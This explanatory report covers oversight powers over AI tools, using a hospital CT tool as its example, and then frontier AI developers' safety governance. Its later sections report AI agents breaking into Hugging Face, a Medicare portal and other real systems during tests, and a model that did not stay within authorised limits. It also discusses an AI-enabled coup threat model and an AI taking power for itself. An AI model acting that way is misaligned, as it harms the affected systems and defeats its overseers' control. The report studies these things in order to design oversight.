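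The two-person rule for restarts is also unjustified here. Each hour without the system now harms two patients, while a wrongful restart harms one. Waiting for a second person would be justified only if a wrongful restart did at least 4.8 times as much harm as an hour without the system. One senior clinician should be able to restart the system at once for a limited time, say two hours, while she looks for someone to confirm the decision. The hospital should record this emergency access and review it afterwards.

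Halting a tool may become more harmful over time as people forget how to work without it. In Allegheny County, each extra point on the score was associated with a 0.8 percentage point higher chance of investigation among screeners who had worked there before the tool was introduced, and about 1.1 percentage points among newer full-time screeners. Cheng and Chouldechova think that newer staff may rely on the tool slightly more. If so, a hospital that wants to be able to halt its tool should have staff practise without it now and then.

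### The AI Act's two-person check

Article 14(5) of the AI Act sets out the two-person check for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. (The details here come from the 2024 text, and it is unconfirmed whether the 2026 amendments changed them.)

Like the restart rule, Article 14(5) requires two people to approve the step that could do harm, while holding back needs no approval. One officer who doubts a match can prevent any action based on it. But the article covers only individual outputs, so it doesn't restrict who can halt the whole system or restart it.

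The word "separately" is important. Suppose that each officer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 1% of them. If the second officer is a subordinate who simply copies her boss half the time, that rises to

0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055

or 5.5% (these figures are invented too). The Act doesn't forbid pairing a boss with a subordinate. A police force could reduce the problem by having the junior officer record her answer first, before she sees her boss's.

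The rule also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the rule may be missing where people need it most.

A hospital shouldn't apply the two-person check in Article 14(5) to every CT output. Two readers for each of 2,000 scans a month would cost far more than the second night reader the clinical lead has already refused to pay for. But the principle of separate judgement applies well to restarts, so the safety officer should write down her view before she reads the lead's.

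### Who holds which power at the hospital

The table is an untested proposal for the CT tool, and its time limits are invented. The digital health team carries out technical changes, such as a new threshold, but doesn't decide on them.

The radiologist must wait 20 minutes before halting the tool because she can already ignore its output on any scan she reads. The chief executive can order a halt because the hospital may have a legal duty to suspend a dangerous tool even if the clinical lead disagrees. The chief executive can't order a restart because she knows the least about the fault and may benefit most from ignoring it.

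| Power | Radiologist | Clinical safety officer | Clinical lead or deputy | Governance committee | Risk office | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read reports | Yes | Writes them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Quarterly page |
| Read live data | Her own scans, and whether the tool is on | Alerts, and cases without names | Team totals | No | No | Whether the tool is on |
| Instruct overseers | No | Advises only | Yes, by written general rules | Yes, by limiting the tool to certain patients | No | Only through the clinical lead |
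| Countermand an override | No | No | Yes, after reading the scan | No | No | No |
| Halt | The affected scanner, if nobody answers for 20 minutes | Asks the lead, then the chief executive | Yes, alone | Yes | Asks the chief executive | Yes, by ordering on-call staff to do it |
| Restart | No | Must agree | Must agree | Must also agree if it ordered the halt | No | No |
| Change alert thresholds | Can propose | Advises | Can propose | Decides | Receives notice | No |
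| Remove an overseer's access | No | No | Until the next working day | No | Must agree to anything longer | No |
| Alter logs | No, but can add a dated correction | Same | Same | No | No | No |

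## How can superiors' access be misused, and what limits it?

Dividing the nine powers keeps the hospital's chief executive away from the restart decision, but it doesn't explain why she might misuse the powers she has. Her motive matters because a rule that stops one manager from hiding a failure may not stop another from keeping a faulty tool in use to make money.

### Four purposes

All the examples in the table are invented.

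| Purpose | Example | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a profitable system running | The clinical lead restarts the CT tool before anyone has found the fault, because a waiting-time target is due | Patients |
| Favouring or harming particular people | A manager at a welfare agency has the system re-examine a neighbour's claim | The neighbour |
| Concealing a failure | An executive cuts the missed bleeds from the board's quarterly page | Later patients, and a board that can't act |
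| Gaining personal control over a powerful system | An executive at an AI developer gives himself access that nobody else has or can check | Possibly a whole country |

One scheme can serve several purposes, as in Robodebt, where officials under pressure to save money kept income averaging going and also hid its lack of a legal basis. A superior can also keep a system running without giving an improper order, for example by setting a target like naviHealth's.

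The log entry for a restart looks the same whether the lead was greedy, mistaken or right. Safeguards should therefore apply to every restart and every threshold change, not only to those that look suspicious. Routine checks also avoid implying that the lead did something wrong.

### Management override of controls

When managers use their position to get round controls that bind everyone else, auditors call it "management override of controls". For example, a finance director might tell a clerk to record next month's sales in this month's accounts. This is unrelated to a radiologist overriding the CT tool.

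The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) covers fraud and applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It requires auditors to treat management override of controls as a fraud risk in every audit, whatever they think of the managers, on the grounds that nobody can predict how managers will override controls. It also warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees, because managers can often manipulate the records or override the controls meant to prevent such fraud.

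This makes sense even in a well-run organisation, and it does not imply that most managers cheat. An auditor who tests a control learns that it worked on the clerk, but much less about the person who can tell the clerk to skip it. The IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) says the standard covers organisations of any size, type or complexity. *Management override*, guidance from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, says the risk varies but is "present in all entities". It counts board members as management if they help to run the organisation.

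Auditors respond with a few required checks, which a hospital could adapt. The suggestions in the right-hand column do not come from the standard.

| What auditors must do | Equivalent for the CT tool |
|---|---|
| Test accounting entries, including some made at the end of the period | Check restarts, threshold changes and corrections to the log, especially just before the board's quarterly page |
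| Look back at how managers' earlier estimates turned out | Compare the savings and error rates that managers promised with the results |
| Ask whether unusual transactions have a sensible business reason | Ask why someone removed one radiologist's access |
| Make some checks unpredictable | Pick the week and the scanner at random |

The look-back is probably the most useful of the four, and hospitals could easily forget it. If the lead has wrongly predicted three times that a vendor's update would fix the false alarms, the governance committee should want better evidence before accepting a fourth prediction.

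### What fraud cases show about rank

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

Investigators named an override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of fraud cases. Only a lack of controls was more common, at 33%. The share for overrides was 19% or 20% at every rank, including ordinary employees, so it is not a measure of management override. Rank made a much bigger difference to the size of the fraud and to what happened afterwards.

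| | Employees | Managers | Owners and executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 41% | 41% | 16% |
| Median loss | $50,000 | $125,000 | $475,000 |
| Median time before detection | 8 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| Organisation dismissed the person | 75% | 68% | 52% |
| Person received no punishment | 2% | 2% | 12% |

In ASIS International's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem* (2024), Andi McNeal of the ACFE explains that people at the top can override controls and know where the business is weak. They also control more money, which would make their frauds larger even if the controls worked equally well on everyone. The low dismissal rate is partly explained by the fact that an owner is unlikely to dismiss himself.

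The sample has serious limits. ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, so the typical fraud is probably smaller. It could use only 2,402 of 10,276 responses, and 43% of the cases came from the United States and Canada. A case counted only if the investigation had finished and the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible, so undiscovered frauds are missing. If executives are better at hiding theirs, the 16% is too low.

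These cases also involve theft, bribery and false accounts rather than managers misusing AI systems, so we can't tell from them how often a clinical lead would restart a faulty tool. They are decent evidence that misconduct by senior people takes longer to discover, which is a good reason not to rely on somebody eventually noticing.

### Insiders at an AI developer

A hospital executive who took sole control of the CT tool would gain very little. The executives of a company that develops the most capable AI systems might gain a great deal, and Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use such systems to seize power over a country. (The details of their argument and recommendations are unconfirmed.)

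Their argument starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed help. They need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and enough refusals can defeat them. If AI systems could do most of that work, a small group would no longer depend on people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make this more likely:

- AI systems that are loyal to a company's or country's leaders, not to the law
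- secret loyalties, which an insider builds into a system and which might pass to the later systems it helps to develop
- exclusive access, where a few people can use much stronger capabilities than anyone else.

They recommend that the rules against misuse bind a developer's own staff, including its chief executive. Few people should be able to use a version of the system without those rules, and the developer should monitor that use. They also want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, to tell outsiders what their systems can do, and to let auditors look for secret loyalties.

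Critics can fairly object that the scenario assumes the systems could replace many kinds of people, including those who use physical force, and that rival developers, courts and foreign governments would fail to respond in time. Davidson and colleagues can reply that the group might need only a short lead over its rivals. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely the scenario is.

Each additional group given access might misuse the system or let someone steal it. Sharing information about capabilities carries less of this risk than sharing the capabilities themselves, so it seems the better place to start. Government supervision also carries a risk of misuse, since a head of state could be the one who seizes power. Several bodies would therefore need to supervise the developer, with no single person in charge of them all.

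A reader commenting on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI, because they couldn't easily use other people to control it. If its goals differed from theirs, it could take power for itself. This risk might deter some plotters, but it would make an attempt even more dangerous for everyone else.

Still, there is a case for basic limits on insiders even if a coup is unlikely. A developer that lets one executive use its strongest system without keeping a record can't show that he isn't misusing it, whether for a coup or for something more ordinary.

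### Six safeguards

Besides its AI framework, NIST publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a large catalogue of computer security measures. Several of these measures suit AI oversight well, although the catalogue wasn't written for it.

**Least privilege** means giving each account only the access its holder's job requires. **Segregation of duties** means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can both carry it out and conceal it. NIST's explanation, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, adds that the people who manage access should not also manage the audit functions. At the hospital, the digital health team creates the accounts for the CT tool, so someone outside that team should manage the tool's log.

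One safeguard is to keep **logs that no superior can alter**. NIST's options include write-once storage, a copy on a physically separate system, and read-only access. The hospital's risk office could keep a separate copy that updates every few minutes, and a gap in the copy should trigger a warning. These measures don't prevent someone from entering a false reason in the first place.

Requiring a second approver from outside the superior's reporting line can limit misuse. NIST calls this dual authorisation and suggests rotating the approvers to reduce the risk of collusion. The hospital's restart rule already requires the clinical safety officer's agreement.

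A hospital can limit emergency access by making it expire. NIST allows for bypassing normal access limits when, for example, there is a threat to human life, provided that the organisation defines the conditions in advance and records each use. Suppose that at 2 a.m. a software update makes the CT tool start flagging almost every scan. The hospital could let the deputy change the alert threshold for four hours (an invented limit). The old setting would then return automatically unless the governance committee's chair had agreed to keep the new one. If the deputy needs this access every week, the hospital has a staffing or design problem and should no longer treat it as an emergency.

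**Automatic notice to an independent body.** The software notifies the risk office whenever someone restarts the tool, changes a threshold or removes an overseer's access, so nobody has to be brave enough to report it. Unlike the Ombudsman in Robodebt, the risk office also wouldn't depend on managers for its evidence. NIST recommends reporting unusual account use, such as logins at odd hours, but warns that this monitoring can reveal private information about staff. The risk office should therefore receive notices about these few actions only, not a full record of what staff do.

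**Protection from dismissal.** In ACFE's cases, tips uncovered 43% of frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half the tips came from employees. An organisation that lets a manager punish overseers who object may lose its best source of warnings. The hospital could require the head of the risk office to agree before anyone dismisses an overseer, cuts her pay or moves her to another job. Proven misconduct would still be a good reason to dismiss her.

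The table gives a judgement about each safeguard, because no study has compared them for AI oversight.

| Safeguard | Misuse it limits most | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege and segregation of duties | Harming or favouring particular people, and gaining personal control | Misuse of powers that the superior's job really requires |
| Unalterable logs | Concealing a failure | Misuse in the open, and spoken orders |
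| Outside approver | Restarting a faulty but profitable system, and gaining personal control | Decisions to do nothing |
| Expiring emergency access | Turning temporary control into permanent control | Harm done before the access expires |
| Automatic notice | Concealment, and repeated favours or harassment | Anything that happens outside the software, and notices that nobody reads |
| Protection from dismissal | Pressure on overseers to keep quiet, whatever the purpose | Misuse that no overseer sees, and small punishments such as bad shifts |

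The most worrying gap is that an approver can't block a decision to do nothing, because there is no action to approve. A superior who wants to keep a profitable tool running often needs only to leave it on, ignore a report or refuse to pay for a second reader. The remedies force a decision: a deadline for a written reply, a list of refused requests that goes to the board, and authority for a radiologist to halt the tool if nobody answers.

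### Delay, cost and collusion

Managers will object that these measures slow them down, and approval does take time. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring it when public safety depends on an immediate response. NIST also publishes three security baselines, which are starting sets of measures for systems of different importance. Two include the management of temporary and emergency accounts, but none includes dual authorisation, so NIST treats a second approver as optional. The hospital needs one only for a few actions that can usually wait, such as restarts. Halts need no approval, and sending notices automatically causes no delay.

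The risk office's workload depends on how many of superiors' actions it checks. Suppose, using invented figures, that superiors restart the CT tool ten times a year, change a threshold four times and reverse 300 overrides, and that each check takes 20 minutes. Checking everything would take about 105 hours a year. Checking all 14 restarts and threshold changes but only a random tenth of the reversals would take about 15 hours.

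The random tenth is better than it sounds at catching a habit. If a superior wrongly countermands k overrides, and a check always recognises a wrong one, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

1 − 0.9ᵏ

A 10% sample has a 52% chance of catching at least one of seven wrongful countermands and an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20, but a single one has a 90% chance of escaping. Sampling therefore suits frequent actions that each do limited harm. The risk office should check every restart, because one bad restart can affect hundreds of scans.

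Collusion is the hardest objection to answer. Two or more people took part in 49% of ACFE's fraud cases. The median loss was $55,000 for one person, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. The true share of frauds that involve collusion is probably lower, because ACFE asked for each investigator's largest case and collusive frauds tend to be large. Even so, 49% is far too high to assume that a second signer has made an independent judgment.

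Vendors made up 29% of the other participants in those cases. The CT tool's vendor also wants the hospital to keep using it, so the vendor's engineer should supply evidence for a restart but never be the second approver. Rotating the approver and using safeguards that fail for different reasons each help a little. Two colluding managers can agree to a bad restart, but they would also have to count on nobody at the risk office reading the notice and no radiologist objecting.

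### A minimum set for a small deployer

A small organisation may not have a second manager, let alone a risk office, but its superiors can still misuse their access. In ACFE's sample, organisations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median fraud loss, at $126,000, though the largest employers lost almost as much. Only 24% of these small organisations had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones, and 16% carried out surprise audits, compared with 52%.

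The IAASB's standard normally requires auditors who suspect fraud by managers to tell the people who supervise those managers. It makes an exception where all the supervisors also help to manage the organisation, because then nobody inside it is independent.

Suppose that a private scanning clinic with eight staff uses the CT tool, and its owner is also the senior radiologist. She can't divide duties among people she doesn't employ, so the clinic needs an outsider, such as a radiologist from another clinic who has no financial interest in this one. The following is an untested minimum, and its numbers are invented:

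1. Anyone on duty who can read a scan may halt the tool alone.
2. An outside IT company keeps a copy of the log that the owner can't change or delete.
3. The tool e-mails the outsider whenever someone restarts it, changes a threshold or removes a person's access.
4. The owner may restart it alone in an emergency, but it switches off again after 24 hours unless the outsider has agreed.
5. Staff have the outsider's phone number, and the owner must give the outsider written reasons before dismissing anyone who oversees the tool.
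6. Once a quarter, on a date the owner doesn't choose, the outsider reads the notices and re-checks 20 random scans.

This might take the outsider two or three hours a month. A clinic that can't arrange even that could start with the second and third items, which need little upkeep once someone has set them up. But if nobody independent ever reads the notices, they can only help an investigator after harm has occurred.

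The owner pays the outsider, which is a weakness. A fixed two-year contract would help, as long as the owner had to tell the staff why if she ended it early. Two clinics could also check each other for free, although each would then have a reason to be lenient with the other. Either arrangement would make it harder for an owner to misuse the tool unnoticed, though neither would stop a determined one.

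### Restricting powers without restricting reports

Telling superiors less is usually the wrong way to prevent misuse, because most of the danger comes from what they can do, and the hospital can remove a power without withholding the related information. The chief executive can't restart the CT tool, but she can safely read every restart decision. If she thinks one was wrong, she can ask the governance committee to look at it again or order a halt.

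Under segregation of duties, people take separate actions based on the same information. The clinical lead and the safety officer can judge a restart separately only if both have the same test results. If the lead receives a full report and the officer gets a summary that the lead wrote, the officer's signature is a very weak check on the lead's judgment.

Withholding reports would also give superiors an excuse, because a chief executive who can't see the error rate can't be blamed for ignoring it. She also can't use her budget to fix it. The less she can change the tool herself, the more she needs reports to know what to ask others to do.

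Two kinds of information are exceptions: named records of overseers' decisions, and warnings about a superior's own conduct. A superior could use either against her staff even without a login for the tool. She should still get a chance to answer a warning about her conduct, without learning who sent it, before anyone decides that she did something wrong.

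## How do frontier AI developers handle this?

The companies that develop the most capable AI systems, often called frontier developers, have published rules for handling reports from oversight staff, usually in a safety framework. This document sets out which dangers a company tests its models for and who decides what to do about the results. If a tester finds that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, or that it doesn't stay within the limits of its task, that finding needs to reach someone who can delay a product the company badly wants to sell.

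### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (latest known version April 2025), staff put their test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept that risk.

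Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group can't block or "filibuster" a decision, and leaders may decide without it. The chief executive or his designate appoints its members and chair for one-year terms. OpenAI wants this rotation to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, which is reasonable, but it also lets him remove a persistent objector when her term ends. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that one past chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had worked at OpenAI for five years, so she knew the models well but was not an outsider.

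The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* lists four members as of September 2024, led by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. The current membership is unconfirmed. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The Preparedness Framework mentions only the board's power to reverse decisions, so it isn't clear whether the committee can still stop a launch without the full board.

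OpenAI's directors also have an unusual legal duty to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. This was one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers it the most important. It is a rare attempt to require the right intentions by law. But it applies to directors, who depend on managers for much of what they know.

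Several changes in 2026 made the chain harder to follow. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gave the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of the most serious risks for the purposes of EU rules. Important changes to that document go to both the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". The document doesn't explain what happens if the Irish directors disagree with the chief executive in California. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

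OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that the safety department now answers to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. OpenAI's chief research officer said this would give safety engineers an earlier say in how the company develops and launches models. It may well do so, but it also puts research and safety under one executive. The Columbia accident investigators objected to a similar arrangement at NASA, though it is unconfirmed whether Glaese is responsible for release dates.

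That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its work to other groups, according to the OECD's machine-written summary *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). No new framework seems to have appeared by late November, but this is unconfirmed.

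OpenAI's blog post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every deployment the framework covers. The word "may" doesn't prove that OpenAI has relaxed the rule, but the new framework should make clear whether it has.

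### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the reporting structure in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and to a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. These two shared their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

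This resembles a two-person rule, but its strength depends on whether the officer is free to disagree with the chief executive. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer made decisions or was there to challenge them. The trust received the reports and Anthropic consulted it on policy changes, but consultation isn't a veto. The trust may also be able to appoint some of Anthropic's directors, though this is unconfirmed. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer, and Anthropic promised in the policy that complaints about the officer would have a route to the board.

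Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026, and it is unconfirmed how much of the structure survives.

Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". An earlier version named examples, including an AGI Safety Council, though this too is unconfirmed. An outsider can't tell from this text who decides or who could overrule them, though Google may have clear internal rules.

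| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Preparedness Framework, April 2025, under revision | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, replaced in February 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, as assessed in 2025 |
| Who receives findings | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unnamed governance bodies |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified |
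| Who oversees them | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not specified |
| Who can reverse a decision | Board | Unconfirmed | Not specified |

### Grades for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI first published their assessment in December 2025. They scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The overall score is the average of four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

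| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Ability to challenge management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 10% or less |
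| Naver | 10% | 18% | 10% or less |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% or less |

The last column rates companies on having staff or committees that can challenge managers' decisions. OpenAI got 50% for its advisory group and lost marks because leaders can make decisions without it. Anthropic asked for feedback inside and outside the company but had no standing group to challenge its leaders.

Another criterion covers reporting risks to senior management and the board. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 75% because both require structured reports that go to specific people. Amazon and G42 scored 50%. Amazon's framework names the executives, including the chief security officer, who must be told when a model exceeds a danger threshold. Naver scored 10%, while xAI and Cohere scored zero.

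OpenAI did worse on some protections that its reports depend on. It scored zero for internal audit. It scored 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because its framework mentions a policy on raising concerns but doesn't promise to protect people from retaliation. Anthropic scored 90% for encouraging staff to speak up.

These scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. A company with good habits and a vague framework would score lower than its practices deserve. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The paper discloses this, but it is still a conflict of interest.

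Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the drafting. If Google DeepMind copied the best governance provisions from the other eleven companies, its governance score would rise from 12% to about 75%. Its overall score would then be

(22 + 21 + 27 + 75) ÷ 4 = 36%

This would put it above Anthropic, even if nobody at Google had changed how they made a single decision.

The two highest scores are also out of date or soon will be. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3 of its policy, and OpenAI is rewriting its framework. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs during the assessment, so the researchers rescored the affected criteria. Other companies may have made changes since, but this is unconfirmed.

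### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, it describes four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
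3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

This is close to the three lines model, except that an outsider does much of the internal auditors' job. The fourth layer is the useful part for reporting, because the checkers' findings should reach directors as well as the managers who want to release the model.

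The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. The signatories accept only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

The Accord also leaves out most of the details that would make the checks independent. It doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what they must test or whether anyone must publish the results. It doesn't set out what the board committee must do about a serious problem either, so a committee could receive an alarming report, ask management to look into it and still meet the Accord's terms. Avani Desai, who runs a company that sells AI assurance and so has an obvious interest in stricter standards for auditors, is right that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

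Even a fully independent evaluator would have limited tools. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) warned that test results often don't predict how a system will behave in the real world. A board committee should know this when it receives a report that found no problems.

Some binding rules may follow. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes new California laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, and a bill in Congress that shares many of the Accord's principles. A federal task force has until about the start of February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

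### OpenAI's outside assessors

The clearest implementation so far came on 16 November, when OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors and linked the agreements to its commitments under the Accord. What most other signatories have done is unconfirmed.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold some information |
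| METR | Alignment (whether models act as intended) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

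The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access", but the access they got is more limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors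 can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The rule about unapproved employees is the most worrying. A concerned engineer might go to an outsider because she doesn't want her managers to know. Apollo's ability to interview her eventually matters less if OpenAI has to be told first.

Apollo's terms on publication are better. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. This is progress from the 2025 assessment, in which all twelve companies scored zero on whether they had promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

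However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The restriction is a sensible protection against rumours, but it works poorly for questions such as whether a manager ignored a warning, where the only evidence might be what two people remember about a meeting.

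OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a repost of CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

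It is also unconfirmed whether the assessors' reports will go straight to the Safety and Security Committee or pass through managers first. The Accord requires the committee to receive such reports, but a summary written by management would be a poor substitute.

### Three cases from 2026

Companies have disclosed much more about what their models did in 2026 than about who inside the company knew.

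| Case | Who knew, and when | Who was told | Who decided | What outsiders can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal in June | OpenAI learned of it in August* | The Australian government, on 10 September* | Unconfirmed | When the news reached OpenAI's leaders or board, and why the government heard when it did |
| Anthropic's review of about 141,000 past test runs* | Anthropic, after searching its records | The public. Who heard first is unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Whether any employee had noticed a problem earlier, and whether the search found everything |
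| OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI staff, from internal tests | The public, through the press and later OpenAI itself | OpenAI, but it hasn't named the person or body | What the advisory group recommended, and whether the board stepped in |

An asterisk marks unconfirmed details.

**The Medicare portal.** Medicare here means Australia's public health insurance, not the American programme in the naviHealth case. ITPro mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government website, but the dates in the table are unconfirmed. If they are right, OpenAI learned of the access one to three months after it happened and told the government 10 to 40 days later. For comparison, the AI Act originally set a 15-day limit for reporting most serious incidents, although it didn't apply here.

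The two delays need different remedies. No reporting line could have shortened the first delay, because nobody had anything to report until someone looked at the right records. The second delay was within the company's control. OpenAI may have needed the time to establish what had happened, or someone may have received a warning and not acted on it. A record of when each person heard the news would show which.

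**Anthropic's review.** After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic announced that its own models had breached real systems during tests, the Free Press Journal reported. The company deserves some credit for searching old records because of a competitor's accident. But the review suggests that nobody had recognised the breaches through its normal monitoring.

A search on this scale was necessary because random checks easily miss rare events, including a superior's occasional wrongful countermand. Suppose, for illustration, that four of the 141,000 runs involved a breach. A random check of a tenth of the runs would have only a 34% chance of finding at least one.

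Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI confirmed in its November post that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

This is the most encouraging of the three cases because a bad finding reached someone who could stop a release and did. Under the 2025 framework, that person would normally be the chief executive or his designate, though the advisory group may have recommended the decision or the board may have insisted on it. The case would be much stronger evidence that the oversight works if the board stopped a chief executive who wanted to release the model. If he made the decision alone, it shows only that he was willing to hold back a model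 that autumn, while the industry was watching.

A court case may eventually bring out more information. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that a culture of putting growth ahead of safety was to blame. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, as happened to UnitedHealth.

### What an ordinary deployer can use

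A hospital could separate written advice from the final decision, as OpenAI does. Under its framework, OpenAI keeps a record of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. If the hospital's clinical lead rejects the safety officer's advice about the CT tool, she should write down why, and the radiologists should be able to read her reasons. The hospital should depart from OpenAI's method of appointment, though, by having someone other than the lead choose her advisers.

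Anthropic's review is also worth imitating on a smaller scale. If the vendor tells the hospital that the tool missed bleeds at another site after an update, the safety officer should search her own log for the same pattern instead of waiting for the next monthly sample. This is manageable at 2,000 scans a month, but the hospital must have kept the log, and six months of records may not go back far enough.

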